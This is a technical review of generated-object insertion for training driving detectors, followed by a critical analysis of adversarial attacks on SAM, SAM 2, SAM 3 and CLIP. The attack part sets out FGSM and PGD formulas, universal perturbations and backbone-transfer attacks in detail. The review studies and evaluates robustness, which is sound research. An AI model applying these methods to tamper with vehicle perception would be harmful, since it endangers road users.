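*Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used SAM 3 to mark where objects could be inserted. For road images from BDD100K, the prompts included "traffic lane", "parking lot" and "crosswalk on road". For drone images, SAM 3 marked roadways and footways separately. Cars, trucks and buses could go only on roadways, while light vehicles and pedestrians could go on either. The prompts avoided words such as "pavement" and "street", which could make SAM 3 merge the road with the footway.

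Their method, SceneP2F, uses SAM 2 to outline some of the labelled objects and an editing model to erase them, then trains a small diffusion model to predict where they were. The diffusion model starts from random centre points and moves them step by step towards plausible positions. The SAM 3 masks guide its attention, and a training penalty discourages boxes outside the permitted regions. Even so, only 63% of the planned boxes had at least 90% of their area inside those regions, compared with 56% without the penalty. A separate network predicts the box sizes, and Huang and colleagues found its predictions less reliable than the positions.

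### Size, light and occlusion

An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high is 100 pixels tall at 15 metres and 50 pixels tall at 30 metres. A car drawn 100 pixels tall at a point on the road 30 metres away would teach a detector the wrong relation between size and distance.

Such errors occur when the depth map is wrong. The estimator used by Petersen and colleagues measures depth relative to the most distant part of the scene, usually the sky. When the car faces a wall and no sky is visible, the inserted objects come out too small. The objects' masks also leave out shadows, so some objects seem to float, but Petersen and colleagues could not test whether this harms the detector.

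Omran, Kalatzis and colleagues (2025) handle occlusion in *Controllable 3D Placement of Objects with Scene-Aware Diffusion Models* by projecting the new object's 3D box into the image and subtracting the masks of everything in front of it, so the generator can draw a car behind a pedestrian without painting over the pedestrian. They control orientation by guiding the generator with a box whose sides are different colours. When they told it to turn vehicles around, 7% still faced the wrong way according to a 3D detector. A 3D label for such a vehicle would have the wrong heading.

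Sometimes the generator fills the region with plausible background instead of drawing the object. This happened often when Petersen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning it on driving images, and almost all of the gain at half resolution disappeared. In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model plan all edits to a scene at once. Of 1,248 attempted insertions, the program accepted 117 in which nothing in the target region had changed. In those cases the detector would train on a box around empty road. Their full method checks whether the pixels changed, then uses a vision-language model to locate the object and fits the 3D box to what the generator drew.

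*VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks for inserted objects that have both an image and simulated LiDAR points. A vision-language model assesses each object's class, scale, placement and visible flaws. A program then estimates the object's 3D shape and rejects it if the dimensions don't suit its type. Between 71% and 80% of the candidates passed, depending on the dataset and models. On the same nuScenes candidates, one vision-language model accepted 81% and another 92%, so a pass is only moderate evidence of a good image.

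### Gains over copy-paste and over no insertion

The table combines Petersen and colleagues' detection results on nuImages and BDD100K with Huang and colleagues' results on UAVDT, a set of drone images of traffic. The UAVDT columns give the average precision at 50% box overlap for the inserted class.

| Training images | nuImages, all classes | BDD100K, all classes | UAVDT, buses | UAVDT, trucks |
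|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 50.4 | 31.4 | 22.9 | 7.2 |
| With copy-paste of real objects | not tested | not tested | 26.8 | 6.6 |
| With X-Paste | 51.5 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 9.4 |
| With inpainting at random places | 51.3 | 32.1 | not tested | not tested |
| With inpainting at chosen places | 52.0 | 32.7 | 31.0 | 12.2 |

Inpainting at chosen places scored highest in every column, but its lead over X-Paste on the two road datasets was only 0.5 and 0.4 points. On nuImages, the gains were mainly in rare classes. The score for trailers, which make up 0.6% of the labelled objects, rose from 21.7 to 25.3, and the score for construction vehicles rose from 35.0 to 37.5. Cars gained only 0.5 points and pedestrians 0.1.

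The UAVDT gains are larger, but a car's camera sees buses and trucks from a very different angle than a drone's does. Huang and colleagues used BDD100K only to test the edited images, not to train a detector. On those images, their method was off by an average of 1.9 objects when asked to add one to five, compared with 5.5 for Qwen-Image-Edit. A detector counted the objects, so some of the error may come from the detector.

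The detector in the first row, trained without inserted objects, may have had fewer training steps than the augmented detectors, as may the real-data baselines in the Cosmos-Drive-Dreams experiments. Petersen and colleagues trained every detector for 36 epochs and added one edited image per original when augmenting. The differences between insertion methods are therefore more reliable than the gains over no insertion.

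### Dream4Drive

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, tested how much this weakness matters. They work mainly at Peking University and the carmaker Xiaomi EV, and their method, Dream4Drive, inserts 3D models into the six-camera videos of nuScenes:

1. Grounded-SAM, which combines a text-prompted detector with SAM, finds an object of the wanted class in an image and cuts it out.
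2. Qwen-Image, an image generator, draws the object from other angles, including sides that were hidden. Hunyuan3D turns these views into a 3D model.
3. A program places the model in a real scene, moves it along a straight path and projects it into each camera. The chosen path also supplies the 3D box for every frame.
4. The program extracts depth, surface directions and edges from the original video, leaving out the regions of foreground objects.
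5. A driving world model, fine-tuned on nuScenes, turns these maps and the projected object into a new video with matching shadows and reflections.

Projecting one 3D model into all six cameras keeps its shape and position consistent between views, which is hard to do by inpainting each image separately. But the world model regenerates the background as well as the object, so the result is less real than an inpainted photograph. When Zeng and colleagues regenerated the whole nuScenes validation set, a detector trained on real images scored 24.4 mAP on it, compared with 36.1 on the real videos.

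A multimodal language model searched the 700 training scenes for ones with a free, straight path, and Zeng and colleagues picked seven. For each scene they made ten videos, each with one inserted object from a different nuScenes class, and kept six frames per video. This gave 420 samples (7 × 10 × 6), compared with 28,130 real ones. The work took under three hours of computing and about five minutes of human labour.

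### The same training length for real and synthetic data

Earlier studies of generated driving data often trained a detector on synthetic images and then on real ones, and compared it with a baseline trained only on the real images for half as long. Zeng and colleagues doubled the baseline's training to match. The table gives the results at a resolution of 256 × 512.

| Training data | Training length | mAP | NDS |
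|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | normal | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Real and 420 Dream4Drive samples | normal | 36.1 | 47.8 |
| Real only | double | 38.4 | 50.4 |
| DriveDreamer and real | double | 35.8 | 39.5 |
| MagicDrive and real | double | 35.4 | 39.8 |
| Panacea and real | double | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| SubjectDrive and real | double | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Real and 420 Dream4Drive samples | double | 38.7 | 50.6 |

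The four earlier generators seem to add 0.9 to 3.6 points of mAP over the normal baseline, but repeating the real images to train equally long adds 3.9 points. Compared with that longer-trained baseline, all four generators lower mAP, by 0.3 to 3.0 points.

The comparison is strongest for Panacea and SubjectDrive. DriveDreamer and MagicDrive score more than ten points lower in NDS than the longer real-data run, but only about three points lower in mAP. Half of the NDS comes from mAP, so the lower mAP explains only about 1.5 points of the gap. The rest must come from larger errors in properties such as speed and heading, which suggests that these two results came from a different detector.

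New versions of existing scenes may still help sometimes. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) reports that adding generated copies of the same scenes to the full real data raised the mAP of FCOS3D from 37.59 to 38.60. The team apparently halved the number of epochs when it added the copies, which would keep the amount of training equal. But the gain is much smaller than most of the gains earlier generators seemed to bring.

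### Run-to-run variation

Dream4Drive gained 1.6 points at normal training length and 0.3 at double that length. The 420 samples lengthen an epoch by only 1.5%, so extra training steps cannot explain the 1.6-point gain. The 0.3-point gain is small enough to be due to chance, and Zeng and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds.

The paper repeated the experiment at a higher resolution, 512 × 768, with three different sets of seven scenes, and the mAP varied by at most 0.2 at any training length. A gain of 0.3 is barely larger than that, and the baseline could vary too. The class scores given for Dream4Drive at normal training length average 40.1, but its reported mAP is 40.7. The two may come from different runs, which would suggest larger variation.

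The results at the higher resolution are better evidence that the inserted objects help. In the table below, "simple projection" means drawing the 3D models directly onto the real images, without the world model.

| Training length | Real only | Simple projection | Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

Dream4Drive's gain fell from 4.6 to 1.4 points when the training length doubled, and stayed at 1.4 when it tripled. A 1.4-point gain is well outside the variation between scene sets. Simple projection achieved most of the gain at normal length but none at triple length. The world model's shadows and reflections therefore seem to matter most once a detector has learned what it can from the real data.

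Inserting objects into 35 scenes instead of seven did not help. The mAP at double length was 42.3, almost the same as with real data alone. Zeng and colleagues suggest that too many unusual scenes dilute the ordinary ones. Adding versions of the original 420 samples converted to conditions such as rain or night raised the mAP by a further 0.3 to 0.6 points.

### Gains on rare objects

Zeng and colleagues report per-class scores only at the higher resolution, so we don't know which objects account for the 0.3-point gain. The table shows how average precision changes between training on real data alone and training with Dream4Drive.

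| Class | Normal length | Double length | Triple length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | +4.0 | +3.4 | −1.5 |
| Motorcycle | +2.5 | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| Construction vehicle | +2.4 | +1.5 | +3.2 |
| Trailer | +3.9 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| Bus | +4.5 | +1.4 | +4.1 |
| Car | +3.8 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Traffic cone | +5.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Zeng and colleagues' statement that most of the gain comes from large vehicles is true for triple-length training, where buses, trailers, trucks and construction vehicles account for nearly all of it. With normal-length training, traffic cones, barriers and pedestrians gained the most. Because cones are common in nuScenes, the improvement from the shorter training looks more like generally faster learning than a remedy for rare classes.

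The bicycle result is the least stable. Between double and triple length, the baseline's score for bicycles rose from 40.0 to 45.4, while Dream4Drive's rose only from 43.4 to 43.9. Rare classes have few test examples, so a single run may not be enough to measure a change of one or two points. The evidence for a benefit is therefore reasonable for large vehicles but weak for bicycles.

### Inserting what the detector misses

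Dream4Drive inserts every class equally, though a detector may already handle some of them well. DriveDreamer-RSI (Yao and colleagues, November 2026) chooses insertions according to the detector's weaknesses. In each of three rounds, it finds the 75 validation scenes on which the detector does worst and the classes the detector misses there. A language-model agent then adds those classes to training scenes with a similar layout, and can also change the weather. A video generator turns each edited image into a labelled clip.

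The detector scored an mAP of 39.8 with real data alone and 41.9 with a generated copy of nearly the whole training set. With the targeted clips, it scored 44.2 after one round and 46.0 after three, using about half as many synthetic frames as the copy. The copy lowered the score for bicycles, while targeted insertion raised the scores for all three classes with the fewest labels.

All detectors trained for 24 epochs, so the real-data baseline probably had fewer training steps here too. If each round continued from the previous detector, as the method's equations suggest, the final one also trained for more epochs. The validation set is a bigger problem because the agent, though it never edits validation scenes, sees images of half of them and learns which objects the detector missed there. Yao and colleagues then measure the improvement on the same 150 scenes. A separate test set would probably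 show a smaller gain.

In *OmniSCS*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) crop an undetected vehicle from a recording, turn it into a 3D model and place it in other reconstructed scenes, where they can also overturn it. Fine-tuning UniAD on such scenes raised its mAP by 5.3 points at a distance threshold of 2 metres. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because the evaluation covered only eight selected scenes and a separate comparison in the same paper gives a gain of 10.1 points at that threshold.

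Synthetic data can be narrower still when it targets a single known failure. *M4World* (2026) adapted a driving world model to a few clips of a truck hauling trees, then generated more such clips to train a detector. The detector found more of these trucks, and its performance on ordinary scenes stayed about the same. The improvement was in recall, which does not count false detections, so a detector that mistook other trucks for tree haulers could also score well. The stable results on ordinary scenes make this less likely.

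## Adversarial perturbations against SAM

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker searches for to make perception fail as badly as possible, whereas weather, dirt and rare vehicles cause failures by accident. SAM's weights are public, so the attacker can run this search on the model itself. Engineers already use SAM to label road images, and some researchers have tested it as part of a driving perception system.

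### One-step and iterated attacks

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the gradient g of the loss L, which gives, for each value in the image, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j$$

Each δ<sub>j</sub> can be at most ε in either direction. The sum is therefore largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

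$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\bigr)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all |g<sub>j</sub>|, which can be large even when each term is tiny. If the average |g<sub>j</sub>| over the 6.2 million values of a full-HD frame is only 0.00001, the sum is 62, and with an ε of 8/255 (0.031) the predicted rise is about 1.9. For a classifier whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, a rise of 1.9 cuts that probability to about a seventh of its original value.

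This calculation assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line, which is rarely true over the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The projection Π<sub>ε</sub> pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. With ε = 8/255 and α = 1/255, a value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after eight steps.

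Some defences make the gradient useless without making the network more robust. Suppose every pixel value is rounded to a multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded result, so the gradient is zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and accuracy under attack equals accuracy on clean images. But a perturbation computed on a copy of the network without the rounding could still cause errors in the defended network.

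Other defences make the loss jagged instead of flat. The gradient at the clean image is then accurate only over a very short distance, so a single full-size step along it fails to find a harmful perturbation. PGD can still succeed because it recomputes the gradient after every step, so a good FGSM score is weak evidence of robustness. PGD also fails if the gradient is zero everywhere, so it is useful to check how the scores change with the perturbation budget. A budget of 16/255 permits every change that 8/255 permits, so worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured accuracy does rise, the attack at the larger budget has missed perturbations more harmful than the ones it found.

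### SAM on SA-1B and KITTI

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, tested the largest version of the original SAM on 11,186 images from SA-1B, SAM's training dataset, and 200 road images from KITTI. They gave SAM one random point on a randomly chosen object in each image and, of the several masks it returned, scored the one that best matched the label.

SAM was robust to most of the 15 standard corruptions. On KITTI, mIoU usually fell by less than 5%, but blur lowered it more. For the smaller half of the objects, blur reduced the overlap between SAM's mask and the object by more than 30%. This matters for driving because distant pedestrians appear small and camera motion blurs them.

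The mIoU in this study is the average of the object's IoU and the background's IoU. The background fills most of the image, so a model that found no object would still score nearly 50. The table therefore also gives the object's IoU alone.

| Attack | Budget | SA-1B, mIoU | SA-1B, object only | KITTI, mIoU | KITTI, object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.5 | 91.1 | 78.2 | 59.7 |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 82.2 | 65.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 |
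| PGD, ten steps | 2/255 | 70.2 | 41.9 | 62.2 | 29.1 |
| PGD, ten steps | 8/255 | 60.7 | 23.5 | 57.0 | 19.1 |

PGD did more damage than FGSM with a quarter of the perturbation budget. FGSM also stopped getting stronger as its budget grew, with SAM's object score on KITTI at 44.1 for a budget of 4/255 and 44.4 for 8/255. SAM has no built-in defence against such attacks, so this small rise can mean that FGSM's single long step overshoots.

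PGD's result also depended on the attack's objective. When Huang and colleagues replaced SAM's training loss with a mean squared error, PGD at 8/255 lowered the object score on KITTI to 10.6 instead of 19.1. A model's score under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on its score under the strongest attack.

### The claim of zero-shot robustness on Cityscapes

A year later, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Anything Models Achieve Zero-shot Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, came to a much more favourable conclusion. SAM's masks have no class names, so they combined it with a segmentation network:

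1. SAM outlines every region in the image.
2. SegFormer or OneFormer, both transformer networks for segmentation, gives every pixel one of the 19 Cityscapes classes.
3. The program gives each SAM region the most common class among its pixels.

The paper's diagram also includes CLIP's text encoder, but no experiment measures its contribution.

The vote in step 3 can correct errors or spread them. Suppose SAM outlines a car of 1,000 pixels and a perturbation makes the network label 400 of them as road. The majority is still "car", so the vote corrects all 400. If the perturbation makes the network mislabel 600 pixels as road, the vote relabels the other 400 as road too.

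Adding SAM to OneFormer lowered its mIoU on the 500 Cityscapes validation images from 83.0 to 80.0. Yan and colleagues also tested 19 corruptions, averaged over the three mildest severities. The combination scored below OneFormer with a Swin backbone on all 19, by an average of 4.6 points. It scored below OneFormer with a ConvNeXt backbone on 18 and beat it only in snow, 58.3 to 57.3. The combinations beat most of the older convolutional networks in the study, but by less than OneFormer alone did.

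At the highest severity, SAM with OneFormer scored 13.4 on pixelated images, and SAM with SegFormer scored 59.4. SAM produced the outlines in both cases, so the difference must come from the networks that assigned the classes.

The attack results are below. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Model | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
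| OneFormer alone | 83.0 | – | – | – | – |
| SAM with OneFormer | 80.0 | 59.1 | 57.6 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| MobileSAM with OneFormer | 75.3 | 56.3 | 52.9 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| SegFormer-b5 alone | – | 56.6 | 49.2 | – | – |
| SegFormer-b3 alone | 81.9 | 49.8 | 37.2 | – | – |
| SegFormer-b0 alone | 76.5 | 35.3 | 22.0 | – | – |
| SAM with SegFormer | 73.0 | 51.6 | 44.8 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| MobileSAM with SegFormer | 68.9 | 49.4 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 20.6 |

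Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record the score of OneFormer alone under FGSM, and they give none for PGD, so the 53.5 for SAM with OneFormer could be due entirely to OneFormer. The SegFormer results are also inconclusive. Under FGSM at 8/255, SAM with SegFormer scored 51.6, which is below the largest SegFormer alone (56.6) but above the two smaller ones (49.8 and 35.3). The paper does not state which size the combination used, so SAM may have raised or lowered the score.

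Under ten-step PGD, SAM with OneFormer lost 26.5 points. SAM with SegFormer lost more than 50, so SAM's outlines evidently did not protect it. The paper attributes the robustness to foundation models' huge parameter counts and training sets, but the results for MobileSAM contradict this. MobileSAM has less than 1% of SAM's parameters, yet with the same class-naming network it scored at most four points lower under PGD. Changing that network changed scores by about 30 points.

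OneFormer may really be more robust than SegFormer, or its gradients may just be less useful to the attack. The paper suggests that OneFormer's inference mechanism may weaken the effect of gradient-based perturbations. That could describe hidden gradients as well as real robustness, and three features of the experiment leave the question open:

- PGD should never do worse with a larger budget, but the score of MobileSAM with OneFormer rose from 49.6 to 52.1 when the budget doubled. MobileSAM with SegFormer also rose slightly, and the two SAM combinations barely changed. Ten steps may have been too few, or too small, to use the larger budget.
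- The scores for both SAM combinations were still falling as the number of PGD steps increased, so a longer attack would do more damage.
- A majority vote has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The attack must have obtained its gradients from another part of the pipeline, and the paper doesn't say which.

Attacking OneFormer alone, and running PGD for longer with several starting points, would settle much of this.

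Under PGD, the convolutional baselines PSPNet and DeepLabV3 scored 28.8 and 29.5, both higher than SAM with SegFormer, but they aren't a reliable comparison. Their scores come from an earlier paper, and the two PSPNet models in Yan and colleagues' own FGSM test scored only 12.3 and 18.3 at the same budget. Ten-step PGD should do more harm than one-step FGSM, so the earlier paper probably used a differently trained network.

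### Which part was zero-shot

Yan and colleagues call the result zero-shot because SAM was not trained on Cityscapes. This is true of SAM's outlines, but mIoU also depends on the class names, which come from SegFormer or OneFormer. The paper states that neither of these networks needs training on the specific dataset for this pipeline, but it does not name any other dataset on which they learned the classes.

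The available evidence suggests that Yan and colleagues used a network trained on Cityscapes. Their code extends an open-source pipeline called Semantic-Segment-Anything and runs it with a Cityscapes setting, according to its index entry, Ecosyste.ms' *robust_sam_iv* (2024). Kim's *Semantic-Fast-SAM* (2026) tested that pipeline with OneFormer networks trained on COCO and ADE20K, two collections of everyday scenes. The pipeline scored 71.4 on Cityscapes, well below the 80.0 that Yan and colleagues report. OneFormer trained on Cityscapes scored 80.3 in Kim's comparison.

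The list of classes is further evidence that the class-naming networks had learned from Cityscapes labels. Cityscapes has a separate class for riders, which COCO and ADE20K lack. A network that never predicts "rider" scores zero on that class, so it would have to average 84.4 on the other 18 to reach 80.0. OneFormer trained on Cityscapes averages only 83.0 over all 19. "Zero-shot" is therefore almost certainly the wrong description of the combination's scores.

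### One perturbation for every frame: SAM 2

PGD computes a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame. It is harder to make, because it has to work on images it was not computed from, but it requires no calculation while the camera is recording. For SAM 2, it also has to work regardless of the prompt:

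$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,p}\bigl[\mathrm{IoU}\bigl(f(x+\delta,\,p),\,y\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here p is the prompt, y is the correct mask, and the average covers many frames and prompts.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, first tried existing attacks at a budget of 10/255. DarkSAM, a universal attack designed for the original SAM, reduced SAM's score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. A DarkSAM perturbation computed on a video's first frame and added to all later frames did little damage to SAM 2, even at 32/255.

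The UAP-SAM2 paper gives two reasons for this resistance. SAM 2 keeps the user's prompt from the first frame, and its memory of earlier frames helps it find the object again when the features of one frame are corrupted. The UAP-SAM2 attack is therefore designed to make objects resemble background, move the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame, and make the features of consecutive frames dissimilar so that the memory misleads the model.

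With point prompts, adversarial perturbations lowered the average mIoU of three SAM 2 versions on three video datasets from above 76 to 41.6. A perturbation budget of 4/255 still lowered the score by about 33 points on average. The perturbations also worked on datasets and SAM 2 versions other than those used to compute them.

The study mentions autonomous driving as a motivation, but it used general video datasets (YouTube-VOS, DAVIS and MOSE) and did not test any road footage recorded from a car.

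### SAM 3 and its shared presence decision

SAM 3 multiplies every candidate's match score by one shared presence score, the probability that the prompted phrase applies to anything in the image. Suppose SAM 3 finds ten cars with match scores of 0.9, and the program keeps candidates whose final score is above 0.5. With a presence score of 0.95, each car's final score is 0.86 and the program keeps all ten. If an attack lowers the presence score to 0.5, each car's final score falls to 0.45 and the program discards all ten, even if their outlines are perfect.

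This makes the presence score look like a single point of failure. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, tested the idea with a universal perturbation at 8/255, computed from 100 images. Mask AP (average precision with masks in place of boxes) averaged 59.4 on clean images across five general datasets. It fell to 57.3 when they attacked only the presence score, 37.5 when they attacked only the match scores, and 18.7 when they attacked the product of the presence and match scores.

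The image encoder was a bigger weakness than the presence score. Wang and colleagues removed each part of the attack's objective in turn, and the attack weakened most without the part that distorts the encoder's features. GRAT, an earlier attack on SAM and models built from it, was not designed for SAM 3's presence score, but it still lowered the AP to 21.8.

The same perturbation, without being recalculated, also lowered SAM 3.1's AP from 45.8 to 13.7. In video, adding it only to the first of 15 frames lowered AP by 4.0 points on the 14 clean frames that followed. Adding it to the first 14 frames lowered AP by 10.4 points on the last frame, which was clean. The memory that protected SAM 2 from some attacks can thus also spread an attack's effects to later frames.

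Zhou and colleagues developed a second attack on SAM 3, AdvPCS, which looks for the prompts that are hardest to defeat and optimises the perturbation against them. They computed the perturbation only on SA-Co, the dataset released with SAM 3, and then applied it to other datasets. The table summarises the results for SAM 2 and SAM 3.

| Model and prompt | Test data | Budget | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
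|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2, point | YouTube-VOS, DAVIS, MOSE | 10/255 | mIoU | above 76 | 41.6 |
| SAM 3, point | YouTube-VOS, DAVIS, MOSE | 10/255 | mIoU | 74.7 | 7.5 |
| SAM 3, box | YouTube-VOS, DAVIS, MOSE | 10/255 | mIoU | 83.9 | 35.3 |
| SAM 3, text | SA-Co | 10/255 | mIoU | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| SAM 3, text | Five general image datasets | 8/255 | mask AP | 59.4 | 18.7 |

The last row uses a different measure and a smaller budget, so the table can't be used to rank the two attacks on SAM 3. Text prompts were the easiest to defeat and box prompts the hardest, probably because a box already gives the object's position and size. None of the tests on SAM 3 used a driving dataset.

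The two studies disagree on how well the older UAP-SAM2 attack works on SAM 3. In the AdvPCS study, it lowered the mIoU for text prompts on SA-Co videos from 68.5 to 1.2. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the average AP only from 59.4 to 56.8. They used a smaller budget and trained each attack on 100 images for one pass, while the AdvPCS study used 1,500 frames and 15 passes. A model can therefore look robust because the evaluators ran a short or poorly tuned attack.

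No tested defence restored normal performance. In the AdvPCS study, distorting the images, up to the highest severity, lowered SAM 3's clean mIoU from about 70 to 40, while the score under attack stayed below 15. Removing some of the network's weights also lowered the clean score without stopping the attack. Wang and colleagues combined the results for several wordings of a prompt, which reduced the clean AP from 59.4 to 16.6. Fine-tuning the part of the network that matches phrases with objects, using clean and attacked images, kept the clean AP at 60.6, but the original perturbation still lowered AP to 20.8.

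A new perturbation computed against the fine-tuned model gave a higher AP than the old one, at 32.3. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the old perturbation, so the new attack must have been badly optimised, and 32.3 does not measure the defence's strength. *Robust SAM* (2025) had already criticised the lack of work on defences that preserve SAM's accuracy as well as its robustness.

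### SAM as a labelling tool and as part of the car

When engineers use SAM to label recorded images, an attacker has to alter the files before the labelling starts. This is difficult with a company's own footage, but easier with public datasets or recordings from outside suppliers. Ordinary blur and small objects are probably more common problems than attacks.

A successful attack on labelling with SAM 3 would mainly remove labels. If SAM 3 returns no mask for "pedestrian", the result is the same as for an empty street, and a detector trained on the frame would learn to treat its pedestrians as background. A reviewer who checks only the masks that SAM 3 returned would not notice the missing pedestrians.

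Prompting with boxes from human annotators is safer. SAM 3 kept more of its accuracy with boxes, and reviewers can see where something went wrong when a box has no usable mask. Engineers could also compare SAM's labels with those of an ordinary segmentation network, since both studies by Zhou and colleagues note that their perturbations may not work on such networks. A second model from the SAM family would be a poor check because the SAM 3 perturbation from Wang and colleagues transferred to SAM 3.1.

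The combination that Yan and colleagues tested has little to recommend it in a car, even without an attacker. They measured 452 milliseconds per image for SAM on an RTX 3090 graphics card, or about two images per second. On the same type of card, Kim measured 1.65 seconds and 19 GB of memory for the whole pipeline of SAM and class-naming networks. OneFormer alone took 0.06 seconds and 3.2 GB, and was more accurate. MobileSAM needs 8 milliseconds, but it lowered the score on unperturbed images further, to 75.3 with OneFormer.

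The risk would be different for a car that used SAM 2 or SAM 3 to track road users through video. An attacker could compute a universal perturbation before the drive, and the experiments with SAM 3 suggest that a few corrupted frames could affect tracking after the attack stops. But the attacker would have to change the digital image between the camera and the network, and the effect on road footage has not been measured.

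## Adversarial perturbations against CLIP and models built on its weights

The universal attack on SAM 3 depended most on distorting the image encoder's features. CLIP is open to the same approach, and an attack on it can affect more systems because zero-shot classifiers, hazard monitors and many vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, use the output of CLIP's image encoder. A single perturbation that changes this output enough can disrupt all of them.

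### Attacking a label and attacking the embedding

An ordinary attack on a zero-shot classifier needs to know its classes. Let φ(z) be CLIP's vector for an image z, ψ(t<sub>k</sub>) its vector for the sentence describing class k, and s the scale factor from CLIP's training. For an image x whose correct class is y, the attacker looks for the altered image z with the highest loss:

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{s\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

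An embedding attack leaves out the classes and the sentences:

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\|_2^2$$

The attacker now needs only the image and the encoder. Suppose the vector had two numbers, 0.8 and 0.6, and two systems used it. One reports rain when the first number is larger than the second, and the other reports a hazard when the second number exceeds 0.7. If the attacker alters the image so that the vector becomes 0.6 and 0.8, both outputs change, even though the attacker knew neither rule.

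The embedding attack gives up some precision because it maximises how far the embedding moves, not the change in any particular answer, but in practice the loss is small. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked a vision transformer that classifies everyday photographs, with a budget of 2/255. PGD with the correct labels fooled it on 99.9% of images, and their embedding attack on 97.9%. Against zero-shot CLIP at 8/255, the embedding attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

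In *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), label attacks with a perturbation budget of 2/255 lowered a large CLIP model's average accuracy on 13 classification datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%.

### Public weights inside a private network

If a carmaker builds its perception network on a public backbone, an attacker can download that backbone and compute perturbations on it, even if the fine-tuned network is secret. If the carmaker froze the backbone and trained only a new head, the perturbations will change the backbone's features in the car exactly as they did on the attacker's copy.

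Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much a shared backbone helps an attacker. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones, varying the training dataset, whether training changed all the weights or only the new final layers, and the number of those layers. They then attacked each classifier using others built on the same backbone as stand-ins for it, which gave about 20,000 pairs of target and stand-in.

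They also tried a backbone attack, which needs no stand-in. It runs PGD on the public backbone B to maximise

$$1-\cos\bigl(B(x),\,B(z)\bigr)$$

This simple attack came close to a white-box attack on the target itself and beat almost all the attacks computed on stand-ins.

Knowing the backbone's weights helped attackers most. In a separate test with a ResNet-50 backbone, an attacker who had only the weights did at least as well on average as one who knew the dataset, the tuning method and the number of final layers but had models with different weights. For attackers who used stand-ins built on the right backbone, not knowing the target's tuning method weakened the attack most, followed by not knowing its dataset and then its number of final layers.

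Attacks built on stand-in models were nearly as strong as white-box attacks when only the target's final layers had been trained, and much weaker when all its weights had been trained. This creates a trade-off for driving, because frozen backbones such as the one in Rein did well in unfamiliar weather. Rein adds trained corrections after each layer, so it lies between the two cases, but the study did not test it.

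The study used four datasets of everyday objects, pets and flowers, and its backbones did not include CLIP. Its comparison with attackers who know nothing about the target also favors the backbone attack, because those attackers could query the target only 10 times per image. Arakelyan and colleagues give 1,000 to 100,000 queries as the usual range.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the CLIP case, using OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, two vision-language models with different language models but the same frozen CLIP encoder. They scored captions with CIDEr, which is higher when captions resemble those that people wrote. Images computed to fool OpenFlamingo at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images computed on LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3.

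Perturbations can transfer very poorly between models that don't share weights. When Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on one CLIP transformer and applied them to a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, the second model failed to rank a correct caption first for only about 6% of images. For two other vision-language models, the figures were 2% and 6%. A carmaker that trains its own backbone from scratch would therefore be much harder to attack in this way, but it would give up the pretraining that made these models attractive.

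### Effects on segmentation and depth

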